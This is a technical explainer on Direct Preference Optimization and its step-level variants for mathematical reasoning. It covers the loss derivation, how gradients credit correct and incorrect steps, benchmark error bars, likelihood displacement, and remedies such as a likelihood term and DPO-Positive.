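# Step-level preference optimisation with DPO: crediting correct and incorrect reasoning steps, and weighting them by margin

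## How DPO learns from pairs of solutions

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on human judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips both stages and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

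The original DPO experiments tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on writing positive film reviews, summarising forum posts and single-turn dialogue. On summarisation, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's output to a human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Unlike the outputs of these tasks, a mathematical solution has a checkable final answer and a chain of steps that must all be correct. Step-level preference optimisation is a family of DPO variants for such solutions. Plain DPO treats a solution as one block, while these variants modify its loss to compare single steps or weight the steps differently.

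### Solutions, steps and probabilities

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a problem $x$ and whatever it has written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole solution $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

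*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines supervised fine-tuning as raising this sum for a set of model solutions. DPO usually starts from a model fine-tuned this way. It trains one copy, $\pi_\theta$, and keeps another frozen as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which it measures all change. Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model for their dialogue task, so they made one by first training on the preferred answers alone.

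A step is one unit of a written solution, usually a numbered step, a line or a sentence, and the boundaries between steps are a convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line so that a program could split solutions at the line breaks. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) treats any run of consecutive tokens as a step, on the grounds that many of the usual divisions are not very coherent. Most solutions in the two datasets it examines have fewer than 20 steps.

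Training on a pair aims to make the preferred solution more probable relative to the rejected one. In mathematics, the preferred solution usually reaches the correct final answer, while the rejected one usually ends in a wrong answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores the individual steps of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on about 800,000 human labels, each marking one step as positive, negative or neutral.

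A training sample that Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, print makes a convenient example. The problem is to evaluate $64^2 - 36^2$. Slightly adapted, both solutions begin in the same way:

1. The expression has the form $a^2 - b^2$.
2. The difference of squares formula gives $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$.
3. Here $a = 64$ and $b = 36$.
4. The sum is $64 + 36$ and the difference is $64 - 36$.
5. Multiply them back together: $(64+36)(64-36)$.

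The preferred solution next finds that the sum is 100 and the difference is 28 (step 6), then that $100 \times 28 = 2800$ (step 7). In the original sample, the preferred text stops at step 6, and step 7 completes it. The rejected solution finishes in one step: $(64+36)(64-36) = 100 \times 28 = 1400$. Its first five steps are sound, and the sixth is right until the last number. The PRM that Yi and colleagues used, which scores steps from 0 to 1, gave the preferred sixth step 0.934 and the rejected one 0.258.

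### From a preference to a loss

DPO needs a rule that connects the quality of two texts with the chance that a judge prefers one of them. It takes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each text a hidden reward $r$. The probability that $y_w$ (the winner) beats $y_l$ (the loser) depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

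Two solutions with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one solution's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is about 95%. The model suits human judges, who disagree with one another, but it suits mathematics less well because a program that compares final answers returns the same result every time. This matters for the effect of $\beta$, described below.

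The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF optimises. For a given reward, find the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over texts that $\pi$ produces, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Now define

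$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. With a little rearrangement the objective becomes $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$ itself: the reference model, with each text's probability scaled up or down by the exponential of its reward.

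Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. The trick in DPO is to run the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the problem but not on the solution, so it cancels when one solution's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley-Terry model uses nothing else. What remains, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward:

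$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Write $\Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the implicit reward gap. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

Computing the DPO loss for one pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of both solutions under the model being trained and under the reference model. No reward model is involved, and the model generates no text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty still enters through the reference model in the probability ratios.

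Papers use the word "margin" differently. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025), for instance, defines the implicit reward margin as the difference of log-ratios, without $\beta$. A target margin is a separate number that some variants subtract from $\Delta$ inside the loss.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for a single pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\Delta)\, \big(g_w - g_l\big)$$

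where $g_w$ is the gradient of the preferred solution's log-probability under the model in training, and $g_l$ is the gradient of the rejected solution's. The bracket is a direction: towards the preferred solution and away from the rejected one. In front of it stands a single scalar, $\sigma(-\Delta)$ times the constant $\beta$, and that scalar applies to every step of both solutions. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round by a wide gap, exactly one half at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and close to 0 once the pair is well separated. (Readers who check this against the original paper should use its main text. The appendix prints the two terms inside the sigmoid in reverse, which would make the weight grow as the pair is learned.)

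To illustrate the loss, suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of $-42$ to the preferred solution to $64^2 - 36^2$ and $-40$ to the rejected one, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Point in training | $\log \pi_\theta$, preferred | $\log \pi_\theta$, rejected | Gap $\Delta$ | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Early | −41.5 | −40.5 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
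| Later | −41 | −43 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| Much later | −40 | −78 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

By the last row, the pair has almost no influence, and training focuses on pairs that the model still ranks badly. Rafailov and colleagues thought this fading was important. They tried "unlikelihood" training, which raises the log-probability of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. When summarising forum posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until it ran out of space.

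In the row marked "Early", the loss has fallen, yet the wrong solution is still 2.7 times as probable as the right one. This can happen because the loss measures change relative to the reference model, so it can fall while the model still favours the rejected text. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises DPO for this. It shows that if the reference model favours the rejected text by more than the true reward difference divided by $\beta$ (in log-probability), then the optimal model still favours it too, and it concludes that DPO and RLHF differ in such cases. That conclusion seems too strong, since by the paper's own formula the RLHF optimum has the same defect. The problem matters more for both methods when solutions are long. With a reward difference of 2 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the threshold is a log-probability difference of 20, and about ninety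 extra tokens with an average probability of 0.8 each are enough to produce it.

At the optimum, the difference between the two log-ratios equals the reward difference divided by $\beta$. A reward difference of 2 therefore moves the log-odds between the solutions by 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and Yi and colleagues used 0.1 for mathematics.

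That account assumes a finite reward difference. Rho recounts an argument by Azar and colleagues that if every label for a pair agrees, the reward difference that best fits the data is infinite, and DPO will keep widening the gap without limit. Labels for mathematical pairs normally do agree, because an answer checker always gives the same verdict, so the loss has no finite minimum for any $\beta$. However, $\beta$ still controls how soon a pair loses its influence: the weight drops to 0.12 once the log-ratios differ by 20 at $\beta = 0.1$, or by 4 at $\beta = 0.5$. The learning rate and the length of training determine where the model ends up.

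### The benchmarks and their sampling error

Most of the evidence on step-level methods comes from two collections of mathematics problems and a subset of one of them. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that take between 2 and 8 steps of elementary arithmetic. Its test set has 1,319 problems. GSM8K's creators estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems are faulty, but that could still mean up to 26 faulty problems in the test set, or two percentage points of accuracy.

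*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Of a few university students given 20 of the test problems, one who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Lightman and colleagues created MATH500 when they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training set to get more training data. They kept the other 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation.

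Scores on all three depend only on the final answer. For MATH, a program extracts the answer from a marked box and compares it with the reference answer, allowing for differences in formatting. A solution that reaches 2800 through two cancelling errors counts as correct. A method that makes the steps sounder therefore raises the score only if it also produces more correct final answers.

These are no longer hard tests for the strongest models. Yi and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 at 94.8% on MATH500. The model they trained themselves, with 7 billion parameters, started at 60.0%, and at that size there is still room to see a difference between training methods. Whether an observed difference is real depends partly on the number of problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar ones. If a model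 answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ problems correctly, the standard error of that figure is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. At accuracies typical of the models in this literature, that gives:

| Benchmark | Test problems | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 89% | 0.9 points | ± 1.7 points |
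| MATH | 5,000 | 55% | 0.7 points | ± 1.4 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 70% | 2.0 points | ± 4.0 points |

The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. For two models near 70% on MATH500, treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points. This overstates the error when both models answered the same problems, because they tend to get the same ones right. Miller recommends computing the difference problem by problem, which removes the shared variation. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 2 points. This method requires each model's result on every problem, which a table of overall accuracies doesn't provide. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating training with different random seeds.

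## What uniform treatment does to correct and incorrect steps

The log-probability of a solution is a sum over its tokens, so it is also a sum over its steps. Call the steps of the preferred solution $s^w_1, \dots, s^w_m$ and those of the rejected one $s^l_1, \dots, s^l_n$. The DPO gradient for the pair is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^w_k \mid x, s^w_{<k}) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^l_j \mid x, s^l_{<j})\right]$$

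DPO therefore pushes each step of the preferred solution up and each step of the rejected one down with the same coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, regardless of whether the step is correct. At the start of training, this coefficient is 0.05 if $\beta$ is 0.1. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) calls the upward push positive learning and the downward push negative learning.

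When coefficients are equal, the size of the push on a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, depends on the model's confidence in the token and not on whether the token is correct. This is because the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ changes with its own logit at the rate $1-p$. With a coefficient of 0.05, the push is 0.035 for a token at probability 0.3 and only 0.0005 for one at 0.99. Much of a written solution is near-certain copying from the line above, so the probabilities of those tokens hardly change at first in either direction. An upward push shrinks as the token approaches certainty, while the factor $1-p$ in a downward push grows as the token loses probability.

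Step-DPO, described in a later section, is motivated by the concern that uniform treatment penalises correct steps in rejected solutions. This concern involves three claims: rejected solutions contain correct steps, DPO makes those steps less likely, and the model reasons worse as a result. The evidence for each claim differs in quality.

### Correct steps in rejected solutions

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that a solution with a wrong final answer can contain correct steps, and that one with a right answer can contain incorrect steps. For example, if solutions have eight steps and each step independently has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, about 57% of solutions contain an error. Those solutions have an average of about three correct steps before the first error.

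Whether DPO lowers the probability of those sound steps depends on how the preferred solution words them. Suppose both solutions open with exactly the same tokens $z$ and continue as $u_w$ and $u_l$. Then

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi(u_w \mid x, z) - \log \pi(u_l \mid x, z)$$

When the preferred and rejected solutions to a problem $x$ share an opening $z$, the term $\log \pi(z \mid x)$ cancels in the difference between their log-probabilities. The same happens under the reference model, so the probability of $z$ affects neither the implicit reward gap nor the gradient. DPO on the two whole solutions is therefore equivalent to DPO on their continuations, conditioned on $x$ and $z$.

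The solutions to $64^2 - 36^2$ are such a pair. Their first five steps match, so training neither rewards nor penalises the difference of squares formula, and it compares steps 6 and 7 of the preferred solution with the last step of the rejected one. Even here, DPO penalises the correct product $100 \times 28$ in the rejected step along with the wrong number after it.

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove a matching result for a simplified model whose trainable parameters are the logits themselves. In that model, one DPO update leaves the probability of every token before the first difference unchanged to first order. In a real network, the cancellation removes only the update's direct effect on the opening. The same parameters produce the opening and the continuations, so changing the continuations can still shift the opening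 a little.

The harm therefore needs correct steps that the two solutions word differently. Independently sampled solutions easily provide them. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, print a pair of solutions to a word problem about hamburgers. Both begin "First, determine the amount of meat", then one continues with "per hamburger" and the other with "required to make one hamburger". From that point on nothing cancels exactly. Both solutions divide 3 pounds by 8 and multiply 0.375 by 24, and one sentence is almost word for word the same in each, but its probability now depends on different preceding text. (Pan and colleagues chose their pairs for brevity as well as correctness, so a rejected solution in their data need not be wrong.)

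How much such a step loses can be estimated from a first-order approximation. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the step's log-probability, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ for those of the two whole solutions. One update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the step's log-probability by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\langle g_s, g_w\rangle - \langle g_s, g_l\rangle\big)$$

For a step of the rejected solution, the second inner product contains $\|g_s\|^2$, the step's overlap with itself. If the preferred solution has a close paraphrase whose gradient is equally long and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $g_s$, the first inner product contains $0.8\|g_s\|^2$, which cancels four fifths of the decrease in the step's log-probability. Without a counterpart, none of the decrease is cancelled. The worst case is therefore a rejected solution that uses a valid alternative method but makes an error at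 the end. For example, if a rejected solution correctly computes $64^2 = 4096$ and $36^2 = 1296$, then wrongly subtracts them to get 2700, DPO lowers the probability of both correct squares when the preferred solution never mentions them.

### Whether this harms reasoning

The third part of the complaint is the hardest to test because it requires separating the treatment of correct steps from everything else DPO does to a model. Setlur and colleagues come fairly close to doing this. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the preferred solutions, and the model being trained generated the rejected ones after supervised fine-tuning. As they added problems, the accuracy of standard DPO stayed largely flat, while a per-step variant kept improving and matched what they would have expected from eight times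 as much positive data.

This is good evidence that the choice of steps matters, but weaker evidence about correct steps in particular. The paper defines the rejected text in its per-step variant as running from the beginning of the wrong solution to its "first pit", the step after which the model's own continuations tend to fail. This drops everything after the pit but keeps the sound steps before it, which get the usual negative coefficient wherever their wording differs from the preferred solution's. Under this definition, the comparison mainly tests what happens when training stops penalising the text that follows an error.

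After a wrong number, a model often continues with valid deductions from it. If the rejected solution went on to halve the false product, 1400, and get 700, the halving would be correct, but DPO would lower its probability along with that of the false product. The direct effect is small, because the model meets this context only after making the same mistake, but the update could carry over to halving in general. Similarly, if a model notices its error and begins to repair it but still fails, whole-solution DPO discourages the check as much as the mistake.

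Uniform treatment also reinforces incorrect steps in preferred solutions. If a solution contains an error and a later correction, both get the same upward push, although only the correction should be encouraged. A preferred solution can also contain an uncorrected error if a second error cancels it or the step is irrelevant to the answer. Setlur and colleagues found that when they used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on more of its own correct solutions to a fixed set of problems, accuracy could level off or even fall. They attribute this to spurious steps that the model learned to imitate. The positive half of the DPO gradient is the supervised gradient times $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, so the same mechanism should operate in DPO. However, bad steps usually appear in rejected solutions too, and DPO pushes them down there, which supervised training does not do.

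Multiple-choice questions are especially prone to this mirror problem, because a model can guess the right letter after bad reasoning. If a model with 77.8% accuracy on four-option questions knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, about a tenth of its correct answers are lucky. The share should be higher among training pairs, because questions the model always gets right yield no rejected solutions and so form no pairs. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a model with that starting accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and its accuracy rose to 86.7% despite the noise. That score counts only final answers, so it would not show whether training had also reinforced the bad reasoning behind lucky answers.

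### Can DPO work out credit by itself?

The best argument against this complaint is that the update from one pair is different from what a model learns from many. Similarly, in linear regression, each observation produces a single error, which adjusts every coefficient in proportion to its variable's value, yet the fitted coefficients differ because the variables occur in different combinations across the data. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) make the corresponding argument for DPO in *From r to Q*.

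They treat writing as a sequence of decisions, one per token. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added. Each token may have its own reward $r(s,a)$, and $V^*(s)$ stands for the reward still to come from $s$ if the optimal model finishes the text, less the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The optimal model then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

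The left side is the implicit reward of one token. The right side is its advantage, the amount by which the token improves or worsens the prospects of the text. When the terms are summed over a solution, every $V^*$ cancels except the one for the bare problem. That term is the same for both solutions, so it drops out of their difference, just as $Z(x)$ did in the original derivation, and leaves the ordinary DPO loss. A model that perfectly fits the preferences on whole answers has therefore also credited every token correctly. In the running example, it would leave the sound steps nearly unchanged and concentrate the penalty on "1400", where the prospects fall sharply.

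A simple count shows how this can come out of uniform updates. Take one possible first step for a problem, and pair correct with incorrect solutions at random. Early in training every pair has weight one half, so the average coefficient on this step is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[P(\text{step} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{step} \mid \text{wrong})\Big]$$

A routine opening that occurs in 90% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones gets no net push. A misreading of the problem that occurs in 2% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones gets a strong downward push. By Bayes' rule, a step is more frequent in correct solutions than in wrong ones exactly when solutions containing it succeed more often than the average solution to that problem. On this view, the harm to correct steps is mostly noise that averages out over more pairs.

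The averaging needs a lot of data. With ten pairs per problem, and a step that occurs in half of all solutions, the bracket has a standard error of about 0.22, so it can easily have the wrong sign for a step that makes a modest difference. Beyond the first step, two solutions rarely share the same preceding text, so DPO relies on the network to recognise the same idea in different words and different problems. The data must also cover the relevant alternatives. A single pair fixes only the total difference between the log-ratios. A difference of 4 fits equally well whether it all falls on the wrong number or is spread over six steps.

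The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each response's reward equal to the sum of its token rewards. When an answer checker supplies the labels, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, so training always stops short of it. The theorem does not determine how the resulting model divides its finite gap among the steps.

There is little direct evidence that DPO learns to assign credit. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, a salary of 250k and a management position. When they coloured the words by implicit reward, the two errors stood out. They give further examples, but describe the observation as qualitative and call for larger studies. Step-Controlled DPO, discussed in a later section, includes similar pictures for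 mathematics, but neither set of pictures shows how often the colouring correctly identifies errors.

### Training on whole solutions that worked

Stronger support for the reply comes from test scores. Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, and sampled 30 solutions for each GSM8K training problem. They paired correct solutions with wrong ones, up to ten pairs per problem, and trained on whole solutions without judging any step. They then repeated the cycle, using the new model both to write fresh solutions and as the next reference model. The loss was DPO plus a likelihood term, the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred solution:

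$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred solution, and $\alpha$ was 1. The percentage accuracies on the three test sets were as follows.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Supervised, on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
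| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO plus likelihood term, first round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO plus likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

The method treats every step of a solution the same way, yet it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6%, more than sampling error could produce. Using rejected solutions clearly helped. Supervised training on the preferred solutions alone raised the probability of the rejected ones nearly as much, and after one round it was eight points behind on GSM8K. On MATH, the first-round gap was only 0.9 points, little more than one standard error. Repeating the training also mattered, since two rounds reached 78.0% on GSM8K, while a single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) also applied DPO in rounds to whole trajectories, and gained 5.5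 points on GSM8K and 5.6 on MATH with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model.

These results show that whole-solution pairs can teach multi-step reasoning, contrary to a strong version of the complaint. Neither experiment included step-level credit, so the results don't show whether it would have done even better.

In the middle rows of the table, applying DPO after supervised training lowered the model's score on MATH from 16.8% to 10.5%, a drop of about nine standard errors. DPO's downward push on correct steps in the rejected solutions may explain part of this drop. However, adding the likelihood term removes none of that push, and it raised the GSM8K score from 61.8% to 73.1% with the same pairs. The term may have repaired some of the damage indirectly, by raising the probability of similar steps in the preferred solutions. Even so, it recovered most of the gain that plain DPO had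 missed without distinguishing between individual steps, which suggests that plain DPO has a second problem.

### When the preferred solution loses probability

When Pang and colleagues trained with plain DPO on GSM8K, the log-probability of the preferred solutions fell, most of all when training began from the supervised model. It rose when they added the likelihood term to the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss. This can happen with DPO because its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected solutions, which also widens when both lose probability and the rejected one loses more.

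Displacement and poor credit assignment are separate problems. Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained models to answer a single prompt with one token, so there were no steps to credit. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes", and they call this kind of displacement benign. Displacement can also be catastrophic. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

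DPO can also credit steps wrongly without any displacement. It may make a preferred solution more probable as a whole while also raising the probability of an incorrect step inside it and lowering the probability of correct steps elsewhere.

Near-identical answers are especially prone to displacement, and Yuan and colleagues give a token-by-token explanation. Suppose the two solutions differ in one number and then continue with the same words. At the number, DPO raises the probability of the right one and lowers that of the wrong one, as intended. At each later word, DPO pushes the word up in the preferred solution and down in the rejected one. Because the contexts are so similar, both pushes act on the same logits in the simplified model. They would cancel if the word were equally likely in both contexts, but Yuan and colleagues assume that it is more likely after the right number, which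 seems reasonable. The push is weaker when the word is already likely, so the upward push is smaller than the downward one.

With numbers, let the shared word have probability 0.9 after the right number and 0.7 after the wrong one, with a single alternative word taking up the rest. The upward push on its logit is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and the downward push is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, which leaves $-0.2$ for the shared word and $+0.2$ for its rival. The log-probability of the word in the preferred solution changes by

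$$(1-0.9)(-0.2) - 0.1 \times 0.2 = -0.04$$

in units of the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. If the right and wrong numbers began equally likely, the right one gains 1 in the same units. Twenty-five shared words after it are enough to wipe that out, and with more than twenty-five the preferred solution as a whole becomes less probable.

Yuan and colleagues checked the prediction on GPT-2 small, a very small language model, with answers that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The preferred answer gained probability when it consisted of that word alone. It lost probability when both answers continued with the same short ending, and lost more when the shared ending was long. Only shared text after the difference lowers the preferred answer's probability, because shared text before it cancels out. Solutions to the same problem have this form when they diverge at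 one calculation and then follow the same steps.

The general condition, called gradient entanglement, depends on the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ of the preferred and rejected solutions' log-probabilities. One update changes $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ in proportion to $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2$. If $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and the inner product is 5, the preferred solution's log-probability changes by $-1$ and the rejected one's by $-4$. The gap widens by 3, so the loss improves even though both solutions become less likely. When $g_w$ is longer than $g_l$, both log-probabilities can rise. Training raises the preferred solution's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths.

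On mathematics, DPO may only rarely raise the log-probability of the preferred solution and lower that of the rejected one, as intended. Pan and colleagues tracked 1,000 of their pairs during DPO training and found that this happened in only 3.4% of them. Both log-probabilities fell in 75.4% and rose in 21.2%. The pairs were selected partly for brevity, so the proportions could be quite different for ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

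Similarity is harder to measure than this analysis might suggest. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues had earlier linked the fall to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other. Razin and colleagues tested this on general chat data and found that edit distance did not predict displacement. Their own measure, the CHES score, did. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors at every position of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

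$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2 = \langle H_w,\; H_l - H_w\rangle$$

A high score predicts a large fall. When models were trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, the order of the scores matched the order of the falls perfectly. In the second form of the equation, a shared opening cancels in $H_l - H_w$ but remains in the first factor, so the score still reflects the indirect effect of the continuations on the opening. That effect tends to be harmful when the rejected continuation is longer, because the internal vectors of current models mostly point in similar directions. High-scoring pairs did often have longer rejected answers.

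In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues give a different explanation that does not depend on similarity. The implicit reward, averaged over text from the reference model, equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so this average must fall as soon as the model changes. If supervised training on the preferred answers produced the reference model, those answers are typical of its text, and their implicit reward should fall too. This fits the steeper decline that Pang and colleagues saw after supervised training. But it cannot fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues also found it in models without supervised training.

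Displacement does not fully explain the damage in mathematics either. On MATH, where plain DPO did worst, the log-probabilities of the preferred responses rose only slightly, but they did not fall as they would under displacement. They changed in much the same way on ARC-Challenge, where plain DPO improved accuracy by five points.

### What the remedies change

Most remedies for displacement adjust the balance between the chosen and rejected solutions. The coefficients in the table show how they affect steps. Here, $c$ is $\beta$ times the sigmoid weight, whose formula depends on the loss, and $\rho$ is the rejected solution's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model.

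| Loss | Push on each preferred step | Push on each rejected step |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $c$ | $-c$ |
| DPO plus likelihood term | $c + \alpha/\lvert y_w\rvert$ | $-c$ |
| DPO-Positive, once the preferred solution has lost probability | $(1+\kappa)\,c$ | $-c$ |
| Bounded DPO | $c$ | $-c\,\dfrac{\lambda\rho}{\lambda\rho + 1 - \lambda}$ |

Each method in the table applies one weight to every step in the preferred solution and one to every step in the rejected solution. These methods can keep the likelihood of a preferred solution from falling, but they don't distinguish its correct steps from its incorrect ones. The likelihood term even reinforces incorrect steps in a preferred solution more strongly.

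In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that the likelihood term overwhelms DPO. They calculate that with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, it pushes on the preferred answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does. This holds when the likelihood term is not divided by length, as in the version they analyse. Pang and colleagues do divide it by length, so at the start of training each token of a 100-token solution gets a push of 0.01 from the likelihood term and 0.05 from DPO. The likelihood term becomes the larger of the two later, when the pair is well separated and the DPO push has faded.

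DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their Smaug models, acts only when it is needed. As Cho and colleagues set it out, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\Delta - \kappa \max\big(0,\, -\hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\Big)$$

DPO-Positive's penalty is zero as long as the preferred solution is at least as probable as under the reference model. Suppose the preferred solution's log-probability falls from $-42$ to $-45$ while the rejected solution's falls from $-40$ to $-50$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the scaled gap between the two changes is 0.7, and the DPO loss improves from 0.693 to 0.403. With $\kappa$ set to 5, the penalty of 1.5 lowers the gap to $-0.8$ and the loss rises to 1.171, so training will reverse the change. Cho and colleagues criticise DPO-Positive because driving the rejected probability to zero still minimises the loss, whatever positive probability the preferred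 answer has. In their toy experiment, the preferred answer kept its probability but gained little.

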